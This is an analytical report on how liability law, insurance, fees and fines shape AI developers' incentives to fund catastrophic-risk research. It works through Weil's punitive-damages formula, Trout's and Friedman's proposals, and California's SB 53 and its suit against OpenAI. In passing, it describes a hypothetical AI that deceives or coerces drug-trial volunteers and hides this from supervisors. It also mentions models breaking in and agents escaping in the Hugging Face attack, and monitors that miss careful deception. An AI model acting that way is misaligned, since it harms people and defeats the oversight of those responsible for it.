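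Human feedback accounted for 31 of the papers, or 39%. Another 19 were on interpretability, 10 on robustness (keeping a model reliable in unusual situations), and nine on tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Only three were mainly about power-seeking, and one was about models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned to study them. The researchers found no papers on risks from interactions between AI systems, or on keeping a misaligned model from doing damage, though they noted that some related DeepMind work on interactions fell outside their criteria.

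Human feedback and robustness, which made up just over half of the papers, also help a company sell its products, as Delaney and colleagues expected. They asked how far each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its systems more useful, and human feedback did well on all three. Making a model less likely to seek power could make it less useful, because a customer may want an AI agent to pursue a goal persistently. So companies seem to do catastrophic-risk research more readily when it shares methods with product work, where g is negative.

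Delaney and colleagues thought that liability for serious accidents might discourage companies from building systems that seek power dangerously. But they also thought it might discourage research on deliberately misaligned models, because the findings could count against the company in court. Wagner made a similar argument about chemical manufacturers' tests.

They expected companies to keep neglecting research on deliberately misaligned models, although they thought Anthropic might continue with it. That expectation has held up poorly. Wang and colleagues did research of this kind when they trained OpenAI's models on bad advice, as did MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in their work on cheating. Both companies published findings that a plaintiff's lawyer might want to quote. Fear of liability did not stop these studies, though it may have kept others from starting.

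### The wider field

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the most recent count and a much larger one, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety, defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290. It overtook AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

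Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva considers this a failure, because harm to Black people in particular gets little attention from safety researchers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

The growth came in the same years as the first lawsuits over generative AI, which seems to count against the view that such suits have drawn work away from the field. But the count covers everyone who publishes at these conferences, including universities, so it cannot show what companies did. The number could also have grown faster without the lawsuits. The definition includes securing models against misuse, so a paper on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into rude answers might qualify.

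Silva also points to large developers' policies on which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such policies by 2024. Most companies' policies, with exceptions such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contain no equivalent trigger for discrimination. If companies simply followed their legal costs, their policies would probably focus more on the harms people sue over. However, a policy is cheaper than research, and a company can change it.

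### Staff and computing power

In the best-known case of a company cutting catastrophic-risk research, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. In July 2023 OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the team's goal of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and he continued similar work at Anthropic.

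Leike's complaint resembles the diversion claim, but it was about developing products, not making them safer. The timing also doesn't fit the claim well. OpenAI disbanded the team 15 months before the Raines sued. At that point it faced copyright suits and Mark Walters's defamation claim, but no suits over teenagers' deaths. Trout cites the team's end as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risk, and he blames that neglect on the race for market share.

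Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, helps explain why that race matters. His economic model divides a developer's computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and safety research, so any extra computing power for safety must come from the other two. In his starting case, safety gets 5%, capability research 50% and customers 45%. These shares are assumptions, but they give some idea of where a company could free up the most computing power. A company that needed more to reduce its chatbot's false statements could take it from capability research or serving customers without cutting catastrophic-risk research.

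A company could also take computing power from safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company can move between uses, and Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its supply. In the model of divided effort, this makes a positive g plausible for computing power, though the company would still have to choose to take it from safety research.

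Anthropic has reported that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The article adds that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its share sale, but did warn that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Leike had also said that safety research competes with model development for resources.

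Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If 12% of all of that had gone to safety, the total would have been about $1.1 billion, a rough upper limit that is less than the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The true figure must be much lower, because a large part of the computing power served customers. The estimate assumes that the July week was typical and leaves out salaries. "Safety" may also include work on product harms, so even an exact figure would not measure spending on catastrophic-risk research.

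A company may describe its priorities differently to investors, who want to hear that it will make money, than to recruits and regulators. Zvi thinks the public version of Anthropic's filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety.

### What Anthropic did after its 2026 incidents

In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had responded to its models' break-ins by halting outside tests of the models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. It also transferred about 150 engineers in response. It later disclosed in its filing for the share sale that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

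Better limits on AI agents can reduce both ordinary break-ins and catastrophic risk, so the response suggests that a warning shot can move a company's effort towards reducing catastrophic risk, as Weil's scheme requires. If the 150 engineers came from product development, safety work gained people, but if some had been studying alignment, the urgent security work may have displaced slower research that also concerns catastrophic risk.

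Liability is only one possible motive here. The victims could have sued, but Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and its business depends on customers trusting its agents. Its staff care about the danger too. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He said the risk from current models was low.

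In August 2026, Anthropic was also working on automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do alignment research. If they work well, a shortage of experienced people will limit catastrophic-risk research less than it does now. But the agents need computing power, so a company could solve its staffing problem and still face a conflict over chips. Anthropic's 12% figure for AI-driven research is therefore worth following.

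### Too little attention to catastrophes, or too much

Experts disagree about which kind of safety work companies neglect. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% said the field should give safety research more or much more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. The share was about the same whether or not the question listed biased AI decisions as an example of safety research, but fewer people chose "much more" when it did. Trout infers that respondents considered catastrophic risks especially neglected.

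That is a reasonable reading, but the difference may partly reflect how people feel about research on bias. The survey questions were also about AI research in general, not any company's budget. The survey supports the underprovision claim to the extent that these researchers know what society needs. It is no evidence for the diversion claim, because nobody asked them what would have happened without lawsuits.

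Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on present harms, including ordinary chatbot errors. Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps they found in company research on both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

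Khlaaf and Trout could both be right, because a company can spend too little on both catastrophic risk and product harms while spending a great deal on making its models more capable. But Khlaaf's criticism makes the diversion claim harder to believe of Anthropic, whose founders and staff would probably study catastrophic risk whatever the courts did (a high b2 in the model of divided effort).

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, gave his personal view that commercial pressure is one reason developers continue developing AI despite the danger. He might notice if lawsuits were pulling people off his projects, but he was not discussing that.

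### What a proper test would compare

None of this evidence isolates the effect of liability, because the lawsuits came at the same time as press coverage, regulators' questions, new competitors and a lot of new money. Comparing a company before and after a suit can also mislead. Suppose a company is sued and its catastrophic-risk team grows from 100 people to 110 over the next year, while the team at a similar company that wasn't sued grows from 100 to 130. If the two teams would otherwise have grown equally, the lawsuit left the first company with 20 fewer researchers than it would have had, even though its team grew.

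A good test would therefore follow several companies for a few years before and after a change in liability. It would track how many staff and how much computing power each company assigns to product safety, catastrophic-risk research and the development of more capable models. Without the figures for model development, nobody could tell whether the extra people working on false statements came from alignment or from building the next model. The test would also need the same definitions at every company, since one may count filters as safety research and another may not.

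It is hard to find an unaffected company to compare with one that has been sued. Most large developers face lawsuits of some kind, and those not sued over a particular harm may still react to a rival's case. If a rival reacted half as strongly as the defendant, as in Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices, a lawsuit that reduced the defendant's research staff by 20 would reduce the rival's by 10, and comparing the two would show a loss of only 10.

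The small number of developers also makes it hard to measure a lawsuit's effect. If a researcher compared one sued company with four others, the sued company would have the largest fall in catastrophic-risk research one time in five by chance, even if the suit had no effect. Several suits at different times would help, if they were not all against the same company.

Studies of other industries often compare places with different laws, as Galasso and Luo did with states' limits on malpractice damages. This works badly for AI because a developer does its research once for customers everywhere, so a change in Florida's law would not affect research in Florida in particular. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers a somewhat better comparison. Because only individuals can claim under it, it should put more pressure on companies with large consumer chatbots in Europe than on those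 selling mainly to businesses. Researchers could compare how the two groups' safety work changes, although the groups may be growing differently for other reasons.

Even this test would depend on internal records that companies have little reason to publish. The lawsuits may make some of them public. If the states pursue their claim that OpenAI broke its promise about computing power, they will need evidence of how much its safety researchers received and when. Those records could show whether their share fell as suits over the chatbot accumulated, but there would be no comparable figures from OpenAI's rivals.

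## Legal proposals to make companies pay for catastrophic risk and its research

Most reform proposals start from one of two weaknesses in liability. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and it keeps only part of the benefit of research that its rivals can copy. Legal scholars have suggested ways to charge developers for a catastrophe that has not happened, and one scheme would spend the money on research. Legislators have mostly chosen to fine companies for poor disclosure.

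### Punitive damages for warning shots

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk while they can still afford to. If an AI system caused an injury small enough to compensate, but in a way that suggested the harm could have been far worse, the victims would receive compensation plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. The developer would pay after the accident, and a jury would have to estimate what might have happened.

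In his example, an AI system recruits volunteers for the trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough honestly, so it deceives or coerces people and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

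Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for cases in which the injuries differ:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the harm the company can compensate. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the company takes precautions against this plaintiff's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity for all the injuries.

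Suppose the system in the drug trial also gave outdated dosing instructions to 100 other patients, each of whom suffered the same $100,000 of harm. That is an ordinary mistake, so it gets an elasticity of 0.2, while the deception gets 1. CT is now $20 million and EA is 0.6.

| | Each deceived participant | Each patient with outdated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation (CP) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
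| Share of all compensable harm (CP / CT) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Relative elasticity (EP / EA) | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Punitive damages (S) | $16.7 million | $3.3 million |

The punitive damages still total $2 billion. If the company had corrected the dosing instructions but not the deception, it would have saved $10 million in compensation, but the deceived participants would have shared the whole $2 billion. Preventing product harms would therefore save the company only the compensation for those harms. In the model of divided effort, Weil's rule raises the reward for catastrophic-risk research (b2) and does not change the reward for product safety (b1).

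### Removing the warning shots and not the risk

A company could also avoid punitive damages by preventing every small accident without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said this worries him. His remedy is the elasticity in the formula, which puts most of the damages on injuries whose prevention would also reduce that risk.

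The remedy is only a partial solution, because the elasticities determine how plaintiffs divide the damages, not how much the company pays. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.2, EP / EA would be 1 for everyone, and the plaintiffs would still share $2 billion. If nobody was injured, the company would pay nothing, however dangerous the system was. This could happen if a monitor caught clumsy deceptions and missed careful ones.

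The scheme also depends on how likely a warning shot is. The company in the worked example has $500 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $20 trillion catastrophe, so N is $20 billion a year. If it also has a 10% yearly chance of a warning shot, and juries award $20 billion each time, it would pay only $2 billion a year on average, a tenth of N. Juries would have to award $200 billion each time to make it pay all of N.

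The company could pay that. But if the chance of a warning shot were 4%, the award would have to be $500 billion, which is everything the company owns. If the chance were any lower, the company could not pay in full. Because the harm is 40 times the company's assets, it could pay the full award only if warning shots were at least 40 times as likely as the catastrophe. If courts held the company responsible only half the time, warning shots would have to be at least 80 times as likely.

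Weil's definition of CT leaves some doubt about whether juries would scale awards up like this. He defines CT as the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct, which would make awards larger when warning shots are unlikely. But in the drug trial, he uses the harm that actually happened.

Scaling also affects a company's incentive to hide problems. If the award is fixed at $200 billion, hiding problems to cut the chance of a warning shot from 10% to 9% saves the company $2 billion a year in expected liability. Cutting the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth saves the same amount if juries notice and reduce the award to $180 billion. A jury could remove the incentive to hide problems by raising the award to about $222 billion, but it would need to know how likely the warning shot had been before it happened.

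Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with dangers that come without warning. He adds that the scheme could work even if no company ever had to pay, because companies would respond to the prospect of paying.

### What courts would allow and what juries could estimate

Besides requiring malice or recklessness, American judges limit how far punitive damages can exceed the compensation, under the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's damages would be for harm that nobody has suffered.

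State courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect them to. The economists Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky had long argued that punitive damages should make up for cases where a wrongdoer escapes liability, but judges did not adopt the idea. Weil puts more hope in legislation. A statute would warn companies in advance, which might ease some of the constitutional concern.

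Estimating N is harder than estimating an injury. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a system could carry out a $1 trillion attack, and a 0.1% chance that it would do so if able, that path adds $100 million to N. The total is a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some paths.

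The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or released the system. Rival experts would testify, and jurors might find it hard to set aside their knowledge of the accident. Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula, in which damages rise with the number of danger signs from a checklist that were present. Weil objects that many of these signs are matters of degree, and that counting them equally is arbitrary.

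Trout doubts that juries could estimate the risk well. He expects their estimates to vary widely and the signal to companies to be so indirect that a strong legal team might look like a better investment than safety. Weil answers that any policy for reducing the risk needs an estimate of its size, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer detailed safety rules, since a regulator must know both how large the danger is and what to do about it, but it is weaker against Trout, whose own proposals also leave the choice of precautions to companies.

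OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026). Under Weil's rule, Hugging Face could have asked a jury to put a dollar value on the harm the escaped agents might have done instead. The elasticity would probably be high, because tighter containment makes both small and large escapes less likely, but the experts would disagree about N.

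None of the damages would fund research. A developer would have a much stronger reason to study its own risk, but it would still earn nothing for the benefit its research brought to rivals.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes requiring developers to buy insurance for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would pay a premium every year, even if nothing had gone wrong. The insurer would set the premium using its own inspections and model of how a disaster might happen.

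Developers' liability would be strict and capped. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer and not against a cloud provider or a customer. Trout's later article on frontier AI adds that the insurance requirement should cover only catastrophes, not routine harms. He would prefer one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and would not let a company meet the requirement with a captive that insures only its parent.

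His model is nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American plant operators must buy insurance, and the law limits what they owe beyond it. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all their liability insurance and sends engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The institute once showed a utility's board and the federal regulator the warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

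A powerful federal regulator also oversaw the operators, so insurance cannot be the only reason for their record. Weil also rejects the comparison because, he argues, engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an AI system of any capability. He therefore thinks developers should bear the whole risk.

Trout defends the limit by arguing that a company's assets cap its liability anyway, so a legal limit well above those assets, backed by insurance, would make more money available than there is now. He doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make companies more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them do less. But he wrote before the largest developers became so valuable, and the limit would now have to be much higher to stay well above their assets. For the company in the worked example, a $200 billion limit would reduce the expected legal cost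 of the catastrophe from $250 million a year to $100 million.

Insurance on that scale doesn't exist. Weil told the AXRP podcast that policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, so developers would have to supply most of the money themselves through a pool.

Trout expects, however, that a pool could fund research that no single developer would, because one insurer covering every developer would collect all the savings. In the example of five developers, a discovery cuts each one's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.09%. If courts hold the developer responsible half the time and each policy pays up to $200 billion, the insurer saves $50 million a year. With policies of $10 billion, it saves $2.5 million. The insurer's research budget would therefore depend mostly on the size of the policies. Both savings are far below the $10 billion a year that the discovery is worth to society.

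### Making developers pay for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Courts would first decide who was liable under ordinary law. The other developers would then divide the remaining damages according to how risky each was. Friedman takes the idea from American state funds that pay the customers of failed insurance companies. Nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which each would owe about $160 million per reactor after a large accident at any plant.

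In the five-developer example, each company already expects to pay $250 million a year for its own catastrophes. Under Friedman's rule, it would also expect to pay $250 million a year for the catastrophes of each of its four rivals, because a $20 trillion disaster would exhaust the assets of all five companies. Its total expected cost would be $1.25 billion a year.

Research that cut everyone's risk by a tenth would then save each company $125 million instead of $25 million. One developer would pay for a $100 million programme alone and would want its rivals to use the results. Friedman also predicts that developers would share alignment tools and monitor one another. He would exempt such cooperation from competition law if necessary.

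The rule would hardly change a company's reason to take care with its own systems. Its own catastrophe would already bankrupt it, so reducing only its own risk by a tenth would still save it $25 million. Under the rule, a careful company could also lose everything through a rival's carelessness. In a disaster costing $1 trillion, however, the company that caused it would pay $500 billion and the other four about $125 billion each, which they could survive.

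Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by computing power, the size of the model and revenue from AI products. These measure how big a developer is but are a poor guide to how careful it is. For similar reasons, Trout criticises the fees the American government charged nuclear operators. The fees rose with a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

Sharing the cost also creates moral hazard, since each company has less reason to be careful. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to collect from the others only after the responsible company has run out of money. He hesitates over this because bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or hand its staff and models to someone less careful. He also notes that the rule has no effect if courts rarely hold the responsible company liable, and most of the problems of proof in AI cases would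 remain.

### A government fee that pays for research

Trout's other 2024 proposal would charge developers for catastrophic risk and fund research on it. The government would insure developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers. Before each training run above a set amount of computing power, the developer would have to pay a fee based on the run's risk.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Since nobody could check answers about disasters that have not happened, Trout proposes paying respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn more. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the group to say that the risk is about one in a thousand, and 30% do, that answer scores well. People tend to treat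 their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each respondent should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

Each developer has an incentive to keep its own fee low, so Trout suggests that the government exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, and he would fine them for doing so. He also wants independent experts to outnumber developers among the respondents.

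The method rewards sincere answers, but experts can sincerely agree on a wrong one. They also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth of them put it at 25% or more. Weil objects to fees of this kind for a different reason, that a charge based on a model's size treats careful and careless developers alike. Setting a separate fee for each company would partly address this objection, if the experts knew enough about each company's precautions.

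Trout would use the fees to match what developers spend on shared safety research, through a formula called quadratic financing. If contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $100 million, the government adds nothing. If five developers give $20 million each, the government adds $400 million, for a total of $500 million. The formula gives more public money to widely supported projects because wide support is evidence that the research is useful to many companies.

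It also corrects the shortfall in the earlier example of shared research, where the efficient budget was $25 billion but private spending stopped at $1 billion. If each of the five developers gives $1 billion, the project receives (5 × √1)² = $25 billion, of which $20 billion is public money. No developer gains by giving more or less. This works only if each developer already pays the full cost of its own risk, which the fee is meant to ensure.

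A developer could defraud the scheme by splitting its $100 million among five companies it secretly controlled and collecting the $400 million. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs rules against this and that researchers should test both methods further.

The table uses the same five developers and the same discovery to compare the schemes.

| Scheme | Who pays, and when | Yearly saving to one developer | Yearly saving to all five |
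|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with the limits in the worked example | The responsible developer, after a catastrophe | $25 million | $125 million |
| Punitive damages | The responsible developer, after a warning shot | Up to $2 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Compulsory insurance up to $200 billion | Every developer, in premiums | $10 million, if premiums fall | $50 million |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer and then its rivals, after a catastrophe | $125 million | $625 million |
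| Risk-priced government fee | Every developer, before training | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The figures for punitive damages assume frequent warning shots and accurate juries, and the figures for the government fee assume accurate experts. Shared liability saves less, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Fines before any harm

California's SB 53, the transparency law of 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

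The law's $1 million limit on penalties applies to each violation, such as a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The limit does not cover damages that victims might win under tort law.

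New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties and fines. The EU's AI Act is much harsher. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any very large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models a share of their worldwide revenue.

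The table shows the maximum fines for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, about the annualised revenue that OpenAI's finance chief reported for the end of 2025.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($600 million) |

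In the worked example, the company would lose $75 million a year by paying for the programme that makes a catastrophe less likely. An EU fine of $600 million would make the programme worth paying for if skipping it carried at least a 12.5% yearly chance of the fine. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which such a company earns in less than half an hour, so it would have to expect 75 maximum penalties a year.

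The state can collect a fine for breaking a duty while the company is solvent and before anyone is hurt, which is a clear advantage over damages. The fine's effect depends on the duty. SB 53 lets a company write its own framework and fines it for breaking it, which gives the company a reason to keep the framework vague. None of the three laws funds research that would help other developers.

SB 53 may have more effect through the information it produces. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law firm ZwillGen notes that employers must not stop covered staff from reporting serious dangers, which makes it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome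 finding.

Schwarcz and Wolff support this approach. Incident reports would give governments and insurers the data that cyber insurers lacked. They think similar reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if officials had not left the job to insurers. They admit that regulators, like insurers, don't yet know which safeguards work best.

### California's case against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, and might have broken SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

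California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun a formal investigation of the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. News reports describe claims under two older and broader laws, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate security or monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

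California's suit against OpenAI comes closer than the earlier state cases to making a company pay for catastrophic risk. Those cases mainly concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users and others, and OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT was safe. Bonta objects to how OpenAI tested its models and says the danger extends to critical infrastructure. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

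Neither SB 53's $1 million limit nor the size of Hugging Face's losses caps such an order. But one of the two models in the test had not been released, so it may be hard to show what OpenAI earned from testing it. Public nuisance is also a new claim for this kind of conduct, and a court may reject it.

### The case for limiting liability

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill that would protect developers from suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes while using their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works. An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against suits over injuries and property damage.

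The economic argument for such limits is that AI benefits people who never pay for it, so a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit may build too little. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants shows that fear of lawsuits can drive suppliers who did nothing wrong out of the market, and that a narrow legal protection can bring innovation back.

Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits directly and leave companies to pay for the harm. He argues that excusing a company from liability subsidises whatever risk it takes, which is a poor way to encourage useful work. The implant suppliers had no part in designing the implants, whereas a developer makes the decisions that determine how dangerous its model is.

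The RISE Act would mostly reduce what AI companies pay for product harms. If liability does divert effort from catastrophic-risk research to product safety, this might free some effort for that research. But in the model of divided effort, weaker liability for product harms removed four units of product safety for each unit of research it added.

Certification could work differently if a state made it depend on catastrophic-risk work. Suppose certification relieved the company in the worked example of a tenth of its $2 billion yearly bill for product harms, but required it to fund the $100 million programme against the catastrophe. The company would be $100 million better off, but people injured by its products would bear $200 million in losses that it would otherwise have paid for. The arrangement would fail if certifiers competed for customers by lowering their requirements, or if they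 checked only for everyday faults.

A federal backstop, in which the government pays for losses above some level, also limits what companies and insurers can lose. The United States has one for terrorism insurance. Trout thinks governments will probably end up paying after a major disaster anyway, so they may as well charge in advance. This supports charging a realistic price, because a free backstop would leave developers with even less reason to prevent the largest accidents than they have now.

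### Grants and prizes

Governments and donors can also pay for the research directly, as Weil recommends. This requires no lawsuit and no estimate of any company's risk.

The known funding programmes are small. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined with charitable donors to create the AI Safety Fund, with just over $10 million. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American donor, asked for proposals in technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with £15 million. These three sums come to about $70 million, less than 5% of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The comparison is only rough, because these are opening budgets from different years and other programmes exist.

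A grant funds work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while a prize pays only for a result the sponsor can recognise. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems. Judges can compare those methods, but nobody could run a similar contest for preventing a catastrophe. Most people expect a year without one anyway, so its absence wouldn't show that an entrant had succeeded.

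Public money may also replace some private spending. In the shared-research example, one developer would spend $1 billion on its own. If the government spent the efficient $25 billion, that developer would stop spending, and total research spending would rise by $24 billion. Public money displaces little private spending here because private spending was so far below what the research was worth.
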